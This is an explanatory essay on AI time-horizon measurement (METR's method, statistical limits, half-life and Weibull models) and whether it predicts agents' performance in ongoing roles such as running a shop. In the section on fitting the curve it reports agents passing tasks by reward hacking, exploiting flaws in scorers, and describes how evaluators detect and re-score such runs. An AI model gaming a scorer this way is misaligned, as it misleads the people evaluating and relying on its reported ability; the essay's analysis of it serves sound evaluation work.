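# Bounded tasks and ongoing roles: what AI time horizons say about sustained work

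## What separates a task from an ongoing role

An AI agent's time horizon expresses its ability in human working time. An agent with a time horizon of two hours at 50% should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley that tests AI models, proposed the measure in March 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, the best systems would carry out month-long projects on their own by the end of the decade.

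Every task behind a time horizon comes to an end and has a result somebody can check. A great deal of paid work, such as managing a shop or looking after a client's account, is ongoing, so a month-long project is not the same as a month on the job. This leaves open whether time horizons predict how well an agent does in an ongoing job, and what a time horizon for such a job would mean.

### Agents, scaffolds and memory

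A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes the core of an agent when other software turns its output into actions, such as opening a file or placing an order, and gives it the results to read before the next step. This software is called a scaffold, or in many papers a harness. It assembles the text the model reads at each step, runs the tools, stores notes and recovers from failures. *Work Agents*, a survey of the field (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), defines an agent as the model and scaffold together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses "agent" for only the model and its prompting, but it also reports that the same model finishes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. The wider definition is safer for measurement because any score depends on both the model and the scaffold.

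A model's context window is the maximum amount of text it can attend to at one step. Everything the agent needs to know about its current job, beyond what the model learned in training, has to fit inside. Some windows hold a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents* that even those fill up, and that performance drops well before they do. Long work therefore runs over many sessions. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote in a blog post quoted by VentureBeat that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

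The usual remedy is external memory. The scaffold keeps files, a database or a running log outside the model and copies the relevant parts back into the window. Chen and colleagues argue that researchers confuse three properties, namely the window size of the model, the number of steps in the task and the lasting memory of the whole system. A scaffold can handle a long task with a short window by summarising as it goes, though it may lose a detail that matters. A system that remembers a customer's favourite tea has long-term memory, even if it never faces a long task.

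Scaffolds also become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. The company now advises questioning such fixes often, because newer models may not have the weaknesses the fixes were meant to correct.

### One shop, two instructions

Imagine an agent that manages a small shop. It can read the till and the bank account, order from suppliers, set prices, answer customers' emails and send messages to the assistant who fills the shelves.

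The owner asks the agent to reconcile last month's invoices. The agent has to match each supplier's invoice with a delivery and a payment, and list the ones that don't match. This is a bounded task, meaning work with a stated goal, an endpoint and a way to judge whether the agent has done it. Chen and colleagues define a task in nearly the same way, as a desired end state and a completion criterion that someone can check.

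If the owner instead writes "Keep the shop running," that is an ongoing role, a responsibility with no endpoint in which new work keeps arising and earlier decisions keep having effects. It includes the monthly reconciliation, along with a lot of work that nobody has written down.

| | Reconcile last month's invoices | Keep the shop running |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Every invoice has a match or a query beside it | None in the work itself |
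| Human duration | A bookkeeper can do it against the clock | Hours per week, but no total |
| Next piece of work | The owner has chosen it | The agent must find it |
| Carried state | Last month's papers, which no longer change | Stock, cash, records, promises and mistakes from all earlier work |
| Feedback | During the task or soon after | Often weeks or months later |
| Judging success | Compare with a correct list | Weigh profit, customers, stock and honest books |

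Work with no endpoint is different from long work, though the two are easy to confuse. Xu and colleagues separate them by asking what has to happen before the agent may regard its work as finished. Even a very long run finishes when the agent submits its result. Keeping an online service within its limits may take only one short run a week, but the responsibility continues all quarter. The shop may be similar, with only ten minutes of work on a quiet day.

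To compute a time horizon, researchers also need to know how long each task takes a person. They can time a bookkeeper doing the invoices, but running the shop has no completion time to measure. If the previous manager stayed for nine years, that would be the length of the manager's tenure rather than the time needed to finish a task.

In the role, the agent also has to notice for itself that a shelf is emptying or that a supplier has raised its minimum order. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is hard because an agent uses a stated objective to tell which information matters, and between tasks it has no such objective. Ordinary agents also do not run between tasks. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) observes that deployed agents act within one context window and then stop until a person restarts them. The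 paper's own system has a clock in the scaffold that starts a new session at intervals, so at least part of what looks like initiative can come from quite simple software.

However, the kind of work doesn't depend on who starts it. According to Dou and colleagues, a one-off report is bounded work even if the agent thought of it, while a correction to how all future reports should look affects every later task, whoever asks for it. A shop owner's short message, "stop buying from that supplier", is a lasting instruction of this kind.

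Carried state is whatever one piece of work leaves for the next: records, stock, money, promises, errors. Suppose the agent marks an unpaid invoice as paid. In a bounded task, that is one wrong line, and the checker takes off a mark. In an ongoing role, the supplier isn't paid and holds back the next delivery, and two weeks later the shop has an empty shelf that nobody connects with the bookkeeping. Problems can also build up without a mistake like this. Dou and colleagues borrow the point from software engineering that a program can fail even when each module does its own job correctly, because the modules rest on assumptions that don't fit together. Similarly, the agent could start a promotion on candles in the same week that it cut the candle order to save cash, even though each decision was sensible on its own.

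An empty shelf is easy to see, but the effect of a price rise is harder to judge. If an agent running a shop raises prices in spring, takings may go up for two months and then fall. The owner may never learn whether regular customers left because of the prices or because a rival opened across the road. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) writes that benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, while in a workplace goals shift and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether the work was any good. He adds that people struggle to judge human workers in the same situations. Some of the difficulty would therefore remain however good the agent became.

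An agent can have some of what a role needs and lack the rest. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of persistence, including memory of past encounters, reusable skills, surroundings that keep changing out of the agent's view, and permissions that outlast the original request. A shop agent that still has permission to use the bank account but has lost its record of what it already paid may well be worse than one with neither. According to the paper, the public evidence is much stronger for completing bounded episodes than for managing obligations over weeks or months.

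### Borderline cases

Some work falls between the two instructions. E-Commerce Bench is a test that gives an agent a simulated year of business decisions. Xu and colleagues class it as open-ended because the agent must respond to whatever happens throughout an agreed interval, and it does have most of the features in the right-hand column of the table. But the year has a last day, after which the assessors can add up a score. An agent that knew the date would have good reason, which a real shopkeeper lacks, to let the stock run out and ignore regular customers in the final week. Unlike the invoice task, which ends when the work is done, a simulation of this kind ends on a set date.

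A long task can resemble an ongoing role. Nijkamp and colleagues asked an agent to reproduce a published result in reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does) and let it run for ten days while a person checked in once a day. The scaffold woke the agent 211 times, and the agent lost and rebuilt its context 47 times and referred 25 matters to the person. Like a shop manager, it chose its own next steps and had to deal with the consequences of earlier ones. The project had an endpoint, since there was a known result to match, but it had no obvious intermediate endpoints. The agent had to write down success criteria and a stopping rule for each of about 40 experiments before running them, and it redesigned one test environment four times. It reproduced the result, though the researchers call this single campaign an existence proof rather than a benchmark.

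Very short work can also stay open. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the agent may not make certain changes to a database until the customer confirms them. Xu and colleagues count this as persistent work because the agent cannot close it alone. It is still a bounded task, since it ends once the customer answers.

### Where the idea of ranking AI by duration came from

Time entered the discussion as a cost of training. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative AI, meaning roughly one that could speed up economic growth tenfold. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated the computation for such a training run as

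*F* × *H* × *KP*^α

where *F* is the computation the model uses per subjective second (roughly, a second of thinking at human speed), *H* is the "effective horizon length" in subjective seconds, and *KP*^α is the number of horizons' worth of data the training needs, which grows with the number *P* of adjustable values in the model. The horizon length is the amount of data a model must process, on average, before one can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. It is longer when the consequences of an action take longer to play out. Cotra thought every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Her median estimate ran from about 10^31 to about 10^38 operations depending on it.

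So Cotra's horizon describes a training problem and is closer to the delayed feedback in the shop than to the length of any task. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* notes that the term is now used differently. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits her report with introducing time horizons but finds its headline forecast, a date in the 2050s, no longer plausible.

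Cotra mentioned in passing that she expected models with short horizons to manage work that breaks up naturally into short, repetitive chunks, such as customer service and personal assistance. Five years later, METR named remote executive assistance among the fairly low-skill work that agents could not yet do reliably. An assistant's job lasts much longer than any single booking or reply. METR did not give this as the reason, but it thought agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

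The modern sense of the term comes from Richard Ngo, who wanted to replace the single threshold of artificial general intelligence with a scale (*Clarifying and predicting AGI*, 2023). He called a system a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI would have to beat most experts at answering questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI at writing short articles or giving legal opinions. His one-month examples include founding a startup and supervising large projects, which already look more like roles than tasks.

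Ngo's scale more or less stops at a year. He argued that longer projects can almost always be broken into subtasks that don't require the full context. If he is right, and if the same is true of open-ended work, the shop differs little from a long list of errands. One reader of the post replied that becoming a surgeon takes more than a year and doesn't obviously break up in that way. Another objected that month-long tasks vary in difficulty, since a person might spend a month summarising an enormous book or inventing a new kind of sensor. Ngo accepted that AI systems would not master all one-month tasks at once, but expected them to do so closer together in time than people would otherwise think.

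METR credits Ngo and Cotra as forerunners. It added a way to measure the scale, which required tasks that a person could finish while being timed. It replaced Ngo's "most cognitive tasks" with a collection of software and reasoning problems, none of which resembles the shop.

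## How a time horizon is computed, and where it stands

METR computes a time horizon by testing people and an agent on the same tasks and fitting a curve to the results. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full.

### Tasks and human times

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. SWAA supplied 66 single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. HCAST supplied 97 software tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research problems that each count as eight hours. One task in the middle of the range, which takes a person 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples. Every task has an automatic scorer.

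METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agent. The paper used more than 800 timed attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* times. If three people need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours, while their ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. The METR researcher David Rein explains in AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the geometric mean stops people who take much longer than others from dominating the result.

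Failed human attempts don't count toward a task's estimated length, although nearly half of the human attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks failed. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR about the limits of the method, says that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. He adds that the estimates would be longer if METR treated a failure after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. Rein would like to use the failures too, but thinks this would require more attempts per task.

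Daniel Filan, who interviewed Rein, also worried that tasks that take people the same time can differ in difficulty. People who can multiply 67 by 34 on paper need a couple of minutes, and people who can solve a simple differential equation may need about as long, yet the equation seems harder. Rein replied that METR wants to factor out expertise. Models could already answer olympiad questions that defeat most people, but still struggled with errands slightly harder than booking a flight. He hopes that task length more closely reflects the number of actions a task requires. If so, task length should be more informative than an exam score about running a shop, since most of that work takes many steps but little rare knowledge.

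### Running the agent and fitting the curve

METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then runs the agent six times on every task in the main set. It counts each run as a pass or a fail. When a task gives a graded score, METR sets the passing score at human performance. For RE-Bench, this is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

The next step is a logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the passes and fails:

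*p* = σ(*β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t*. For each agent, the fit estimates *h*, its 50% time horizon, and *β*, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight hours to 16.

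Suppose an invented agent attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths, six times each.

| Human time | Passes out of 60 | Observed rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 54 | 90% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 36 | 60% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 24 | 40% | 34% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 10% | 12% |

The values that make these results most probable are *h* = 2 hours and *β* = 0.66. No task in the example takes two hours, so the time horizon is a point on the curve between the observations. Since σ(1.386) is 0.8, the 80% horizon on the same curve is *h* divided by 2^(1.386/*β*), or about 28 minutes. The models in Kwa and colleagues' paper similarly had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

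METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks. To estimate the margin of error, it randomly resamples task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times, repeating the fit each time.

Agents sometimes pass a run without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scorer. METR looks for this cheating, known as reward hacking, with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to re-score them. The time horizon of an agent that often cheats on long tasks therefore depends partly on how cheating is scored. For example, if half of the invented agent's passes at four and 16 hours were cheats, and the reviewers changed them to fails, its time horizon would drop from 120 minutes to 83.

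### A scale of difficulty

The time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, using human working time as the unit. Despite its name, it is not the length of time an agent can work alone, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might take 20 minutes to do a task that takes a person two hours. Likewise, an agent that works on a research project for ten days doesn't necessarily have a ten-day horizon.

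A task's measured length also depends on how well the person being timed knows the project. METR's tasks are self-contained, so the people it times start out knowing nothing about the project. METR recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. On a small set of real changes to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish a contractor's two-hour task in seven to 24 minutes. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

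A time horizon compares the agent with a person on their first day, which is a serious complication when applying it to an ongoing role. A manager who has run a shop for nine years knows which supplier is always late and which customers pay at the end of the month, and much of the manager's speed comes from that experience. A time horizon doesn't measure whether the agent would gain as much from experience as a person does.

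Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relies on "an exceedingly small, biased sample" of its peers. Kwa concedes that each task has few human timings. However, the team found that adding random error to the times made little difference, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length. This is a good defence of the growth trend but a weaker one of any single value in hours, since a different group of people could take longer or shorter on every task by the same factor.

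### What counts as one task

METR requires a task to be a coherent, self-contained piece of work that can't be trivially split into independent parts. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, it has done a thousand hours of human work, but METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times because a thousand people could each take one problem. A search through an enormous pile of text can be split up in the same way. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that only make sense to someone who knows what has already failed.

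Under METR's rule, developers can't lengthen a time horizon by adding more of the same work. If each month's invoices are independent, a year of reconciliations is a short task done 12 times. Running the shop is awkward to classify because it can't be divided into separate tasks like this, but it also has no endpoint, so it has no length under the rule.

### What a 50% success rate looks like

An agent at its 50% horizon might fail half the time on every task, always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the rest, or fall somewhere in between. GPT-5 fell in between when METR looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. Its time horizon was then two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

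How failures are spread across tasks affects how much retrying helps. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. If instead a third of tasks always succeeded, a third always failed, and only the rest had a 50% chance on each attempt, that figure would fall to about 62.5%. A shop agent that cannot read one supplier's unusual invoices, for example, would probably fail on them every month. Somebody would also have to recognise which attempt had worked.

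In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In 83% of system-task pairs, the repeated runs either all passed or all failed. The expected share would be about 60% if the runs were independent and succeeded at the rates the standard curve predicts.

### Where the values stand

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR reportedly found that some capabilities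 were still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgment.

METR needed the longer tasks because its previous suite had run out of range. That suite, Time Horizon 1.1, dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks. In May, METR used it to measure an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. These are some of the earlier results from the same suite:

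| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

All but the last row come from the table METR published in January. In March, METR corrected a fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so these five values are best read as historical estimates.

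The estimated growth rate of time horizons depends on the starting year. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Using the January 2026 task suite, METR estimated doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

Part of the faster recent growth comes from the choice of tasks. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although most of the models were the same. GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, while the time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It had no rigid rule for selecting them, and it says the revision showed how important it is to define which tasks the suite is meant to represent.

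### How precise the numbers are

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from less than a working day to more than a week and a half of full-time work. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote at the time. To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of where its abilities end.

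The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had usable human timings for only five of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Cotra, who had joined METR by then, gave this as one reason for not taking the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Kwa reports a related concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

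METR has more confidence in the trend than in any single value. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in difficulty for AI, so choosing unusually easy ones raises all models' time horizons together but leaves the growth rate about the same. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

Another possible bias is harder to quantify. Developers train their models heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, which may lead time horizons to overestimate real-world performance. Kwa concludes that to avoid this, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, which is hard. Running a shop isn't marked automatically, so a shop agent may well have had less practice at its job than at METR's tasks.

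### Reliability above 50%

The 80% horizon looks more useful than the 50% horizon, since a shop owner would hardly accept invoices that are right half the time. But METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. Both values come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so a change at one end of the curve moves the other.

Suppose a new version of the invented agent passes 18 of the 60 runs on 16-hour tasks, up from six, and does exactly as well as before on everything shorter. Refitting the curve raises its 50% horizon from two hours to about two hours and 55 minutes, but lowers its 80% horizon from 28 minutes to 22, even though the agent does no worse at any task length. The curve flattens to fit the extra successes, which lowers the success rate it predicts on short tasks.

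Claude Opus 4.5 may be a real example of this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates of its time horizon as four hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. The article noted that the 80% figure was about the same as for older models and concluded that Opus 4.5 stood out mainly on longer tasks. That may be right, but the shape of the curve could account for some of the gap between the two estimates.

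Kwa mentions tasks that are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%, because errors are costly and hard to spot. For the invented agent, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about one minute. That number would mean very little, since the shortest task in the example takes 15 minutes and the agent failed a tenth of the runs at that length.

According to Kwa, measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time would have a 61% chance of passing 50 independent tasks in a row, so a 50-task test could hardly distinguish it from an agent that never fails. Even with 300 tasks, it would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tasks have to be diverse because a narrow set could miss the kind of problem that would make the agent fail in actual use.

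The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were broken or unfair, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR expects horizons at higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But both horizons are calculated from the same two-parameter curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measurements would be.

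### Does each doubling mean the same?

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI system rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Kwa had suggested a more flexible curve for anyone with enough tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian tried one in October 2026. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which could bend but never turn downwards. All 26 AI systems shared the same curve:

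log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here *α* is the ability of one system, and the function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI. If *f* is a straight line, the formula is METR's with a common slope. A second version also allowed a task's difficulty to differ from what its length suggested, and repeated runs on the same task to resemble each other.

The resulting curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes people 30 minutes is barely harder for an AI system than one that takes them two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

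To test the new curves, Nguyen and Fithian fitted them to some families of tasks and used them to predict the results on the rest. Both versions did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with time horizons between two and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest systems. So the study changes the middle of METR's chart more than its recent end, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

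They also compared METR's time horizons with their own estimates of *α*, rescaled to fit the same chart, and found the two almost identical. METR's chart may therefore track general ability at software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes and hours are inaccurate.

For months-long work, the far end of the curve matters most, and there is almost no data there. The longest tasks Nguyen and Fithian had took about 30 hours, and they see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising in the same way beyond that. If the curve flattens again, time horizons could leap from days to months with little real progress. If it steepens, time horizons could stall while the agents keep improving.

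Kwa thinks there is no right answer to what a three-year time horizon would mean, because none of the tasks he was writing about involved a continuing exchange with a human. It could mean that an agent can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that the agent can do the person's job completely independently.

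## What chaining tasks predicts for a role

Running a shop has no set length in hours, but most of the work can be divided into tasks that can be timed. The chain model treats a role as a sequence of these bounded tasks and multiplies their success rates. If an agent succeeds at each task with probability *p*, and no result affects the next, its chance of getting *n* tasks right in a row is *p*^*n*.

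Suppose the shop needs ten half-hour tasks a day, and the agent has a 98% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of a faultless day is 0.98^10, or about 82%, and its chance of a faultless 30-day month is 0.98^300, or about 0.2%. It would have to get 99.77% of its tasks right to have an even chance of a faultless month, and 99.98% to have an even chance of a faultless year.

The same arithmetic applies to people. A human manager who got 98% of tasks right would almost never have a perfect month, yet shops with such managers stay open for years. So it matters both whether *p*^*n* correctly predicts the chance of a faultless run and whether the role requires one.

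Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that *p*^*n* is a lower bound even when tasks aren't independent, as long as the agent's chance of completing each task, given that it has completed all the earlier ones, is at least *p*. Real agents may not meet that condition. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on artificial tasks, such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. A geometric decline like *p*^*n* fit the results better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But when agents had to follow a hidden trail by looking up one item after another, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time over eight steps and only 13% over 16. Two independent eight-step stretches would both have succeeded about 76% of the time.

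### An agent's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning inside METR's tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *T* is the agent's 50% time horizon, which is also its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

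Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any of them fails the whole. How the task is divided doesn't affect its chance of success, so an hour's work is equally likely to succeed as one 60-minute task, six 10-minute tasks, or a 20-minute task followed by 40 one-minute tasks. By this rule, the shop agent that gets 98% of half-hour tasks right has a half-life of about 17 hours.

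The model also predicts horizons at other success rates. Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.8 gives *t* = *T* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, so the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. With horizons doubling every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

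Ord compared his curve with METR's by eye for six agents and found that it fitted roughly as well, with one adjustable number instead of two. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports a similar result for a collection of maths problems, where exponential decline and a METR-style curve ranked AI models in nearly the same order. But a good fit in the middle of the range doesn't show which curve is right at the ends, and the shop's half-hour tasks at 98% are near one end.

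### What the measured ratios show

The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon gives a simple check on the half-life model.

| Estimate | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, revised in 2026 | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, first estimate | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
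| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is close to the prediction. The two Opus models are far below it, which suggests they fail at short tasks much more often than their half-lives imply.

Some of this gap comes from the method. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that a few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR treated every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass for Opus 4.6, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. This raised the ratio from 0.10 to a little over 0.2. Errors in the recorded times for people to complete the tasks also push 80% horizons down.

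The prediction for the shop depends heavily on the choice of curve. With a half-life of 12 hours, Opus 4.6 would succeed at about 97% of half-hour tasks and have a 75% chance of a faultless ten-task day. On the curve that passes through both of its measured horizons, it would succeed at about 87% of those tasks and have a 24% chance of a faultless day. Predicting how a chain of short tasks will go requires the success rate on short tasks, and a 50% horizon of many hours is a poor guide to that rate.

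### Does the risk of failure fall during a task?

Ord gave up the constant risk in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*)

The number *s* sets the time scale, and *k* sets how the risk changes as the task goes on. If *k* is 1, the risk is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls, and if *k* is above 1, it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model. They were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and the value for people was about 0.37. The Weibull curve fitted about as well as METR's own, and each was the better fit for seven models.

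Ord now concludes, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents do better on long tasks than a half-life implies, and worse on short ones. If the Weibull shape parameter *k* is 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. The Weibull gives a 99% horizon 20 times shorter than METR's curve does, and Ord says the data can't settle which is right. He calls horizons at this level deeply uncertain, though much useful work requires that reliability.

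If an agent's risk of failure falls as it works, dividing a role into short tasks would make failure more likely. *On economics of ASI agents*, a forum post, argues that each fresh agent starts again at the high early risk. An agent with a 50% horizon of 17 hours and a *k* of 0.6 would have a 72% chance of completing one five-hour job, but only a 44% chance of completing ten separate half-hour jobs. With a constant risk, both chances would be 82%.

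Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, objects that METR's curves can't show whether the risk of failure falls within a task, because they mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the shop's suppliers send tidy invoices and half send messy ones, and the agent's risk is constant within each kind of job but much higher for messy invoices. Nearly all the successes on long jobs will then involve tidy invoices, so the combined curve will flatten as though the agent became steadier as it worked. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that any METR-style curve with an 80% horizon below a quarter of its 50% horizon is compatible with a constant, falling or rising risk.

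Repeated runs are more informative. If the risk of failure is constant, passing the same task four times is as hard as passing one task four times as long. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average.

A falling risk would produce the opposite. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model, and for five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates pointed to a rising one. In the newer data, that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Even if the risk does rise, the cause could be that errors build up during a task or that difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test agents on the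 same task at several lengths. Until they do, a shop owner can't tell from METR's data whether splitting a five-hour job would help.

### Failures that come in clusters

Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's repeated runs that agents tend to fail at the same tasks repeatedly. Two shops with the same average success rate can therefore get very different results over a month.

Suppose that six of the month's 300 tasks are invoices in a strange format, and the agent fails all six but does everything else perfectly. Its success rate is still 98%, but a faultless month is impossible. If the six invoices arrive on the same day, 29 of the 30 days (97%) are faultless, compared with the 82% expected if failures were independent.

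Success rates could also vary between shops. If an owner has 100 shops, the agent might fail every task in two of them, because it can't read their tills, but succeed at every task in the rest. The average is again 98%, and 98 of the 100 shops have a faultless month. Variation between the tasks of one shop makes a perfect run less likely than the average rate suggests, while variation between shops makes perfect runs more common.

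Clustered failures can also be easier to fix. A single note about how to read the strange format could prevent all six failures next month.

### Adding repair

In the chain model, one mistake makes the whole month a failure, but a shop can keep running with mistakes in it as long as somebody fixes enough of them. At ten tasks a day and 98% success, the agent makes one mistake every five days on average. Suppose the agent or a person fixes 90% of these mistakes, after an average of two days, and nobody fixes the rest.

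The average number of fixable faults open at any time is the rate at which they arise multiplied by how long they last, or 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36. This average is the same after a month as after nine years. If faults arise at random, no fixable fault will be open about 70% of the time. The lasting faults accumulate at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 a day, which is about seven a year, or about 66 over nine years.

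So the agent with a 0.2% chance of a faultless month could still keep a shop in good order on most days. How well the role goes depends on three things that a time horizon doesn't measure: how quickly people or software find mistakes, how many they can reverse, and how much damage the rest do.

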